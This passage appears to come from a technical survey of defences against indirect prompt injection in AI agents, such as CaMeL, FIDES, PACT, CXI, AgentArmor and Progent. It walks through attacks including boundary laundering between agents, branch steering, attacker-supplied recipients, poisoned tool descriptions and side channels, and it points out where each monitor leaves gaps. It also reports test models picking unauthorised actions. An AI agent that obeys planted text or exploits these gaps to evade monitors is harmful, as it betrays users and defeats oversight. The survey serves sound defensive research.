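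CaMeL also increases token use. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. This was the largest increase of any defence in the comparison.

Much of the lost utility comes from planning before seeing any tool output. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner must write code to handle the output before it exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's developers had done. Most of the remaining failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was necessary, but the program didn't include it. In other cases, a specialist agent couldn't find data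 for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the lead agent's program continued without accounting for the change.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to hold to fixed steps, because almost every action depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write branches for everything it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in the longer programs were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, even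 though its planner never sees the screen.

### What the planner reads

Misleading text can compromise a fixed plan if the planner relies on it, and poisoned tool descriptions can mislead IPIGuard's planner in this way. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by planning before the model has seen any installed tool. Using only the user's request, it makes up abstract tools, such as a file reader and an email sender, and writes a plan that uses them. It then matches each abstract tool to an installed app and checks the resulting plan against rules about where information may go. ACE blocked every attack from two benchmarks of indirect prompt injection and completed over 80% of the tasks in a general test of tool use. However, when Girrens and Wang tried abstract planning in their own system, most of its failures came from made-up tools that it couldn't match to real ones.

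Li and colleagues also show that a system can be attacked if it makes a plan but doesn't keep to it. IsolateGPT, an earlier design, writes a detailed plan but keeps only the list of apps. During execution, a model chooses the next app after reading the results so far. Li and colleagues successfully attacked IsolateGPT through a malicious app's output and through an app's description.

Untrusted content can also reach the planner through the agent's memory. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and stores the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice from the day before. If the planner reads the stored text, Monday's untrusted content influences Tuesday's plan. Their system, SPA, shows the planner only a description of each stored result, such as its format and what it represents. SPA retrieves the actual content when the plan runs, without showing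 it to the planner. Without further restrictions, SPA still retrieved the stored result in 95.4% of the cases where a later request needed it.

Text can also turn from data into instructions when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. The lead agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, but it didn't change the plans of the lead agent or the database agent. However, the lead agent's request to the notification agent included the summary, and the notification agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The resulting plan contained an extra step that emailed the data to an outsider.

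Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it is hard to avoid. Suppose a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough that some request can make one agent pass a tool's result to another in an instruction. The receiving agent's plan then depends on untrusted data, so the system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has it individually.

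Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it doesn't. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool's output out of the instruction. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases, averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the additional loss of utility was 3.2 points.

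These figures come from CaMeL without policies, so all the protection came from the fixed programs. The benchmark has also become easy for some models. GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of zero even without a defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general robustness. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

### Using a plan to check an ordinary agent

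Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and use a plan to monitor it. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and produces a set of expected actions. The agent works normally, with no restrictions on what it reads. When it attempts a tool call, PlanGuard compares the tool and its arguments with the expected set. An exact match passes. A second check follows the exact comparison because a model may phrase the same legitimate action in different ways.

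This gives a detection signal that IPIGuard and CaMeL don't produce, since a call outside the expected set suggests that something has changed the agent's behavior. But an agent may also depart from the plan for good reasons, such as needing a lookup the plan didn't include, so such a call doesn't prove a takeover.

Dongol studies a blunter measure he calls a fence, in which a monitor takes tools away from the agent as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. To judge whether it works, he compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the reference agent also leaks. For instance, if a user has told an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who obtains the calendar through an injection learns only what an ordinary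 request would have revealed.

Dongol proves that any plan is secure against information leaks if the monitor removes every tool an injection could call, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted content, and never restores those tools. Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs, verified the result. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one call, and that neither secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys an injection. It doesn't cover injections that make an agent do something harmful without revealing information.

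In the email example, a fence around the email tool would block both the attack and the task, because the agent has to send its summary after reading the page. Dongol's definition of security doesn't account for this loss, because the reference agent couldn't send the email either. He notes that a monitor that refuses every call would count as secure.

Human approval can keep the tool available, but if the user approves only the use of the email tool, an injected call can use that approval before the planned call does and send a different email. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this.

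### Prompt Control-Flow Integrity

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents PCFI, a defence that is named after CFI but differs from it by checking how an application assembles its prompt before the model sees it. PCFI labels each part of the prompt with its source and ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's message and retrieved documents. Lower-ranked text may contribute content to the task but must not override anything ranked above it.

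PCFI enforces this in three stages. It scans the user's message and the documents for suspicious phrases, then looks for text that imitates the markers of a higher-ranked source, which it can remove. Finally, it blocks the request if lower-ranked text matches a list of forbidden patterns.

Alam and colleagues tested PCFI on 150 requests they had assembled themselves, 100 of them attacks. It intercepted every attack and none of the harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. This is weak evidence because the test is small and, as they acknowledge, pattern matching may fail when an attacker rephrases the text. They also did not measure how many of the attacks would have fooled a model.

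The larger difference from CFI is that PCFI has no graph of permitted actions. It examines a single request, and Alam and colleagues say that chains of tool calls would need a richer design. If hostile text on the web page got past the patterns, PCFI would have no plan to compare the agent's next call against. It is therefore closer to a scanner for planted instructions than to IPIGuard or CaMeL.

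### What the plan leaves open

If a plan contains branches, an attacker can have some influence over what the agent does even when it follows the plan exactly. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, their planner writes a step for closing cookie notices, and an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks it and lands on a malicious site. Because the click was in the plan, this attack is the agent counterpart of control-flow bending.

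A larger gap is that a fixed plan can still take its arguments from untrusted content. In the email example, the user named the boss, so the recipient was settled before the agent read the page. Suppose the user had instead asked the agent to send the summary to the contact person listed on the page. The plan would contain the same two calls in the same order, but whoever wrote the page would choose the recipient's address. Neither IPIGuard's graph nor CaMeL's program would prevent this by itself.

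Users often make requests whose details depend on untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday. The assistant has to identify those people from the mailbox, so a plan fixed beforehand can specify that it will send emails but not how many or to whom. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that untrusted data can still influence the recipients and the text in this design.

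Girrens and Wang write that "fixing control flow does not fix information flow." With a fixed plan and no restrictions on where arguments came from, their system, SPA, completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's user tasks. When they added checks that reject any plan in which untrusted data reaches a sensitive call, attack success fell to zero, but SPA completed only 29.0% of the tasks. Most of the loss came from the checks rejecting plans that passed tool results to sensitive actions, which many legitimate tasks require.

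## Can tracking where each argument came from catch a takeover on a permitted path?

Supplying the recipient, file path or command for a call the agent already plans to make is the equivalent of a data-only attack on ordinary software. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can mistake untrusted data for trusted data and act on it while still doing the user's task.

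To catch a takeover on a permitted path, a check needs a record of which sources contributed to each value, called its provenance. Several designs build that record with information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and restricts where the labelled data may go.

### Trust labels and how they spread

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES, an agent design that puts two labels on every piece of data. Microsoft, where they work, says FIDES is now an experimental feature of its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026).

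The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more cautious label of each kind. Trusted text joined to untrusted text is untrusted. If users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

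Ordinary software can copy a value's label along with the value. Labeling a language model's output is harder, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context produced a given word. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model read.

This rule severely restricts an ordinary agent. Once the agent has read one web page, its context is untrusted, and so is every tool call it writes from then on. If the policy allows only trusted actions to have side effects, the agent in the email example could read the page but couldn't email anyone about it.

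FIDES avoids this by keeping the page out of the planning model's context, as CaMeL does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as versions of the Dual LLM pattern. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can summarise the stored page and store the summary in another variable. The planner then requests an email to the boss with that variable as the body. Because the planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading the page, both are trusted and only the body is untrusted.

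FIDES plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance, as CaMeL does. Its planner can read any result that wouldn't lower the label of its context.

Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of the latest three emails contains a meeting request. The model without tools reads the emails and may answer only yes or no, so the planner never reads a sentence that it could treat as an instruction. FIDES records the yes-or-no restriction in the answer's label, so a policy can allow one bit of untrusted information where it would reject free text. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, and the date and guests still come from the email.

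FIDES also allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is permitted to read the data. On its own, this rule doesn't stop planted text from steering the agent, but it limits what a steered agent can leak.

### What the FIDES tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools. The percentages below are the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

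| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts leave out some cases that AgentDojo scored as successes. Costa and colleagues excluded these after inspecting them, for instance because the policy permitted the action or the attack had changed only text.

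With policies enforced, both agents stopped every attack, but FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average across the four environments. The difference rose to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that made better use of the variables. Many of the remaining failures in banking were by design. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment.

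The zero is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack plants text there. Someone deploying a real agent has no list of the fields attackers will use, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted could let an attack through.

According to the paper, the policies in this test do not check tool arguments. They depend on whether the planner had read untrusted text before it chose the call. So the test shows that planted instructions couldn't determine which calls the agent made, but it is much weaker evidence that the policies would stop an attacker who leaves the calls alone and supplies a false recipient.

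### Why one verdict on a whole call fails

A stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted, but then the boss would never get the summary, because its text comes from the page. Fan and colleagues turn this dilemma into a short proof. They compare a legitimate run, W₁, with an attack, A₁:

W₁: recipient ← user, body ← web page

A₁: recipient ← web page, body ← web page

A monitor that judges the whole call by whether untrusted data reached it can't distinguish the two runs, because untrusted data reached the call in both. Blocking such calls stops W₁, which the user asked for, while allowing them lets A₁ send the email to an address the attacker chose. A monitor that checks each argument separately can distinguish the runs, because the recipient comes from a different source in each.

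Fan and colleagues count FIDES and CaMeL among the systems with this flaw, which is fair for the policies in the FIDES test but not for either design as a whole. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, and a CaMeL policy can also restrict a single argument. But in both systems, whoever writes the policies has to work out which arguments need protection.

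### PACT's roles and provenance tags

Fan and colleagues' own monitor, PACT, gives every argument a role and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. The four trust levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted constants from the agent's own software, the user's words, output from internal tools, and external content such as web pages and emails.

| Role | Examples | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
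| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | User |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | User or trusted, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | Trusted |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | External |
| Selector | Object ID, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Option to overwrite a file | A cautious default |

Every value v also carries a provenance tag:

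π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩

Here O is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ is its trust level, and B lists any outstanding conditions on its use. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When two pieces of data are combined, the result keeps every source and condition from both and takes the lower of their trust levels, so mixing trusted text into a web page can't make the result trusted.

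Just before a call runs, PACT checks each argument. Its trust must reach the minimum for its role, none of its sources may be on the argument's forbidden list, and no condition may be outstanding. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the whole call. In the email example, the checks come out like this:

| Value | Sources | Trust | Used as | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boss's address | User | User | Recipient | User | Pass |
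| The summary | User, web page | External | Body | External | Pass |
| An address planted in the page | Web page | External | Recipient | User | Block |

PACT would also block the email if the user had asked the agent to write to the contact person listed on the page, because that address comes from the page too. A block therefore shows that outside content reached a protected argument, which can happen without an attack.

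PACT's most detailed contracts allow exceptions for such cases. A trusted procedure can certify a particular value for a particular role, for example after someone confirms it. The value's recorded sources don't change, and the certificate applies only to that role.

The list of sources matters most when a value passes through several tools. For example, text from a web page may go through a formatting tool and come out with the higher trust level of an internal tool's output. The text's list of sources still includes the web page, so a contract can still reject it. When Fan and colleagues removed the list of sources in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%. Removing the roles instead cut utility from 100% to 40% and didn't improve security.

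### PACT with true and inferred provenance

Fan and colleagues first gave PACT the correct roles and the true provenance of every value. On 17 small scenarios involving tools such as email, files and calendars, it allowed all nine legitimate actions and blocked all eight attacks. Their simplified version of CaMeL blocked all the attacks but also six legitimate actions. Their simplified version of FIDES blocked three legitimate actions and missed five attacks. PACT also made no mistakes on 180 further cases, including 30 that the team generated after fixing the contracts.

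These tests confirm that the rule works as intended. But PACT was almost certain to do well on them, because the scenarios depend on the distinction it makes and it was given correct provenance information.

In practice, PACT has to infer those answers, because the model writes a tool call as plain text with no tags. It infers roles from each tool's description, for example by treating an argument called "recipient" as a target. To trace where a value came from, it looks for an exact match with something the user wrote or a tool returned, and then for simple transformations of known values. If the source of an authority-bearing argument is still unclear, PACT assumes low trust. It sends other doubtful cases to a language model.

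The team ran this automatic version on AgentDojo with five models. These are the results for the three that they call the strongest:

| Model | Utility: no defence | Utility: CaMeL | Utility: PACT | Security: no defence | Security: CaMeL and PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

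PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL at the same level of security, although the team again used its own version of CaMeL. With GPT-4o-mini, PACT completed 45 of the 97 user tasks, CaMeL completed 30, and the undefended agent completed 58.

The security figures are weak evidence. They cover 27 injection tasks, and the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them, so PACT had at most three attacks left to stop on each model. For the other two models, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another.

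Checking each argument's origin helps only if the required level of trust depends on the argument's role. On one of those two models, requiring user-level trust for every argument gave 100% security but only 14.4% utility. Accepting external content for every argument raised utility to 18.6%, the same as PACT, but lowered security to 92.6%.

PACT's weakest part is its inference, which assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of provenance labels correctly on 20 real tools. Many mistakes only block legitimate work, because PACT defaults to low trust when its inference is uncertain. Giving a tool's output too much trust is dangerous, because a protected argument can then accept a value that an attacker supplied.

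Systematic errors in the roles are also dangerous. With some additional safeguards switched on, security was still 88% when Fan and colleagues assigned half the roles wrongly at random. It dropped to 40% when they labelled every target as content.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that PACT doesn't cover an attack in which planted text gets the model to call a dangerous tool with trusted values. Every argument would pass the check, even though the user never wanted the call. Santos-Grueiro deals with this in Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), which requires separate authority for an action's fields, its effects and the call itself.

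Field authority covers arguments such as the recipient, along with the choice of tool and any claim that someone has approved the action. Content that an attacker could have written may not fill these fields directly. It has to go through a typed release, in which trusted code validates one value and clears it for one field:

W → D → X

The build log described earlier is writable content. Trusted code can confirm that a file path in the log is valid and release it for the path field, which is protected. After this typed release, the log's text still can't determine which tool the agent uses or whether a change is approved. If the agent only needs to quote the log in a comment, it can copy the text as opaque data, which has no authority.

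Effect authority covers content that does something on arrival, such as a software patch, a database query or a shell command. This content often has to depend on untrusted material, such as the bug report that prompted a patch. CXI works out what the patch would change, including the version of the code it starts from and the contents of each file before and after. A validator then approves that exact change. If someone applies the same patch to a different version of the code, the approval no longer holds.

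Invocation authority determines whether a call may happen and how often. Even a call with correct arguments may be unauthorized, since planted text might cause a second write to a live database when the task needed only one. CXI therefore issues a single-use permission for each call and records its use in a ledger.

The three kinds of authority must all refer to the same action record, or manifest. The manifest contains digests, which are short fingerprints of data, for the action and for each piece of evidence behind it. If anything changes after approval, the digests no longer match and the call fails. For a manifest m, the rule is:

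Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

In the email example, the recipient is a protected field, and the body can be treated as opaque data if nothing at the other end acts on it automatically. The permission covers one specific email, so an injected call can't use it up before the intended email is sent.

### What CXI's results cover

Santos-Grueiro ran 720 episodes on AgentDojo and observed no escapes, meaning that every action CXI let through had authority for its fields, its effects and the call. The agents completed the task safely in 199 episodes. The 720 episodes cover six test conditions, so 199 out of 720 isn't CXI's own completion rate.

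In a separate test of 400 coding episodes, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, again with no observed escapes. In 73 of the other episodes, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, the proposed change wasn't authorised. In the remaining 35, the agent made an authorised change that didn't solve the task.

In tests that offered both an authorised and an unauthorised action, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 cases, and commercial models did so in 85 of 400. CXI blocked all of these unauthorised actions.

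Santos-Grueiro also tested a simpler check based on each argument's role and provenance. It rejected 12 of 20 attack cases, while CXI rejected all 20. The simpler check is similar to PACT but not the same, and the cases were built around failures that CXI addresses.

An escape is a breach of the policy, so the number of escapes means little if the policy is wrong. CXI doesn't determine whether an authorised change is desirable, whether its validators are strict enough or whether the agent did the task well. It relies on sound host software, tools and approval records. It also doesn't guarantee that an outside service will carry out an action exactly once.

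An audit of the policies for 24 types of action recorded 18 problems, nine of them severe. Some policies missed content that could have an effect, and others allowed approval in ordinary prose. Santos-Grueiro reports no remaining blockers in the final set, but policies for other tools would need their own review.

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine provenance tracking with a check on effects and report a much smaller loss of utility, at most three points on the full benchmarks. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. However, their strongest guarantee applies to a strict configuration they did not test. The configuration they tested can restore a call that one of the checks proposed blocking, which may explain some of the saved utility but can also remove part of the guarantee.

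### Influence inside the model

Narisetty and colleagues point out that a monitor that sees only tool calls and their results can't observe how the model turns untrusted text into an argument that looks trustworthy.

Comparing the argument with earlier text doesn't fully solve this. In Santos-Grueiro's example, hostile text leads the model to choose a tool from the developer's trusted list. A comparison would match the tool's name to that list, but CXI treats the field as untrusted because hostile text influenced the choice.

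FIDES cautiously treats everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, so it has to hide a lot from the planner. PACT lets the model read the text and then estimates where each argument came from. This allows more flexible work, but the estimates are often wrong.

CXI can restrict what the model reads while it writes a protected field. The software generates each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted information and values released for that field. With an open-weight model, the software can also block the model's internal attention to text marked as untrusted and log that it did so. With a commercial model, the developer can control and log only what goes into the prompt. Santos-Grueiro does not claim complete independence from untrusted content in either case.

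Tracking where each argument came from depends on correct original labels. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed underspecified how to assign them. They also warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### Implicit flows and side channels

Labels follow data as it moves, but an agent can also reveal information without moving any data, which is called an implicit flow. Suppose an agent reads a private file and books a meeting only if the file mentions a merger. The calendar entry contains no text from the file, but anyone who sees the entry learns something about the file.

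FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take two sets of data, d₁ and d₂, that look the same to an outsider but contain different secrets, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that the results also look the same:

d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

The condition applies the same steps to both sets of data and doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of steps or their timing. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because in practice it would stop an agent from taking almost any publicly visible action after reading something private.

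Implicit flows can also let an attacker steer the agent. In the meeting example from FIDES, the untrusted email influences a single yes-or-no answer that determines whether the agent creates a calendar entry. A policy that lets the agent use this answer also lets the email influence whether the entry is created.

CaMeL has similar gaps. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers demonstrated two side channels against it, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that an attacker can trigger. The developers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's use of Python contributes to the difficulty. In Python, an error can change which code runs next, which makes it hard to give strong guarantees about where information goes.

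*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an agent may learn from a blocked call that a protected record exists, then reveal this in a later call that contains no protected data. Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refusal and treats the next call as possibly influenced by it. ARM blocked three attack scenarios that a simpler provenance check missed. But it can also block harmless calls that happen to follow a refusal, and the three scenarios don't measure how often that would happen. Chinaei considers complete tracking of implicit flows impractical because the model's reasoning is opaque.

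### Harmful text in a permitted field

Because the web page is allowed to determine the body of the boss's email, a false or slanted summary passes the same provenance check as an accurate one. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile message could also make the summary empty. A policy could prevent this by requiring the body to come from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't send any summaries of outside content.

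Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers explicitly leave such attacks out of scope. PACT shows the same gap on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour. It blocked 90.1% of the cases involving loss of property but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation.

The text can also cause harm after it leaves the agent. Under CXI, text copied as opaque data counts as untrusted again if it reaches another agent that can take actions. This helps only if the second agent's actions also go through CXI.

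## Can a monitor check an agent that plans as it goes?

A plan with a branch can handle a request such as "read this email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to my calendar", although the email's author still influences which branch runs. For other requests, the possible actions aren't known in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in a colleague's to-do email. The agent learns that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack only after it opens the email. A plan written beforehand would have to stop at opening the email. A monitor for such an agent has to let it plan as it goes and judge each call when the agent proposes it.

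### When outside text may give instructions

In what Wang, Li and colleagues call context-dependent tasks, an agent may need to use something it has read to fill in an argument, choose between two branches or do a calculation, or it may need to follow instructions it has read because the user told it to. An attacker can exploit each kind of dependence. They judge 34 of the 41 defences in their survey unable to support such tasks.

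Permission and takeover are hard to tell apart here because the same evidence fits both. If the user has told the agent to read a to-do list and pay the bills on it, paying a false bill appears to fit the request, since the agent calls the payment tool with details from the list, as the user asked. This is why An and colleagues advise users to avoid such requests.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that most instructions an agent meets in outside text are helpful, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence can score well on that benchmark by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction it finds.

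Li and colleagues built their own benchmark, AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 on AgentDojo. The researchers tested ten defences and found that almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

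*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by what the user's request leaves open. The request leaves open the action itself in 12 tasks and an argument in 30, and it specifies everything in the other 18. Complete delegation is therefore the less common case, even on a benchmark built for open-ended work. An and colleagues' advice seems reasonable for a user about to tell an agent to follow whatever instructions are in a file. It is much harder to follow when only an argument is missing, which is very often the case in ordinary requests.

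### AgentArmor's graphs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, let the agent plan freely and treat the record of its run as a program to analyse. Before each tool call takes effect, AgentArmor builds three graphs from everything that has happened so far:

- *The control-flow graph* contains the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results, in order. It also links each choice of tool to the earlier text that led to it.
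- *The data-flow graph* leaves out the reasoning and shows where each argument came from. It adds files and other data that a tool uses without mentioning them in its output.
- *The program-dependency graph* combines the two, so that it shows what influenced both the choice of tool and each argument.

A registry supplies facts that the record lacks. For a tool that copies a code repository, for example, it records that data goes from the web address in the call to a new folder on the user's computer. The registry also gives known tools and data a security type, which consists of a confidentiality level and an integrity level, each low, medium or high. AgentArmor passes these levels along the graph. Like FIDES, it gives a value with several sources the highest confidentiality and lowest integrity among them. A checker then tests the proposed call against the rules for that tool.

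In Wang, Liu and colleagues' worked example, a user asks an email agent to find messages from Alex. One message contains a planted request for a payment, and the agent tries to make the payment. AgentArmor's graph links the payment tool, the recipient and the amount to that message, which has low integrity. A rule forbids an email agent from making payments with arguments that come from a low-integrity source, so AgentArmor stops the call.

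This control-flow graph contains the transfers that the agent has made or is about to make, including the attacker's. The types and rules do all the enforcement, whereas in ordinary CFI the graph defines what is permitted.

A wrong link can give data the wrong type, and a language model infers many of the links. For each proposed call, AgentArmor gives this model the earlier prompts, the tool results and the agent's reasoning, and asks which of them led to the choice of tool and to each argument. If the model wrongly attributes a planted account number to the user, the number gets high integrity and passes even a strict rule. The opposite mistake, attributing the user's own number to an untrusted source, blocks legitimate work.

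Wang, Liu and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee correct inference, so attackers may be able to get around the check. The model that infers the links also reads the attacker's text. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which proposes another monitor, notes that injected text has already manipulated language models used as detectors.

### What AgentArmor's results cover

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut attack success from 41% to 3% and lowered utility by one percentage point. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned to resist injection (SecAlign) and with two defences that restrict the agent from outside:

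| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| SecAlign | About 2% | 76% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |

Simpler defences did worse. Repeating the user's request after every tool call left attack success at 28%, and marking tool results with special delimiters left it at 23%. Choosing the permitted tools in advance brought it down to 6%.

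AgentArmor's loss of utility is small only when there is no attack. It stops the whole run when it finds a violation, so the user's task fails along with the attack. With GPT-4o, utility was 72% without an attack but averaged 48% across nine styles of attack.

Results with AgentArmor also varied across five models from 2024 and early 2025. Attack success ranged from 0.03% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.2% for GPT-4o, and utility from 41.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 87.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

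Wang, Liu and colleagues examined the failures by hand and found that most came from tasks that tell the agent to follow instructions in a file. When the user has told the agent to do this, AgentArmor by default treats the file's instructions as legitimate. Against the plainest style of attack, it caught only 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with GPT-4o, although there were few of these.

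Developers can turn off this default, which makes AgentArmor detect more attacks but also block more legitimate runs. This kind of monitor therefore performs worst on the tasks that motivate its use. AgentDojo has so few of these tasks that they barely affect the averages.

### Progent's rules for each call

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, checks every tool call against a list of rules, without trying to reconstruct why the agent proposed it. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. One rule might allow Slack messages only to the user's own account. Ordinary software does the checking, without a language model. It applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

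In Progent, people can write general rules that apply to every task, and task-specific rules cannot override them. A language model writes the task-specific rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any untrusted content. The same model can propose new rules as the agent gathers more information.

Updates are the risky part, because the model has to read tool results to write them. Progent handles this in two steps. The model first decides whether a call could make an update necessary, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

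A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. In their to-do example, it works like this:

1. The first policy allows only a search for the colleague's email.
2. The email asks for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting. This is an expansion, and someone approves it.
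3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name. The model restricts posts to that name, and this takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver reports an expansion, which the approver can refuse.

The solver treats the second and fourth steps alike, because in both an email has led the model to ask for more tools. It can prove that permissions would grow, but not that the user would want them to. Progent is still an improvement because it turns a silent takeover into a request that somebody has to judge, but deciding whether the user would want the added permissions remains the hard part.

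### What Progent's figures measure

Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and Progent largely preserved utility. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. The researchers excluded two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, since Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within the tool calls a task needs.

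They also approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. Since nobody refused an expansion, the 1.0% figure doesn't test monotonic confinement. It shows that the model rarely proposed the rules an attacker needed, which is encouraging, but the solver is meant to keep security from depending on the model's judgement.

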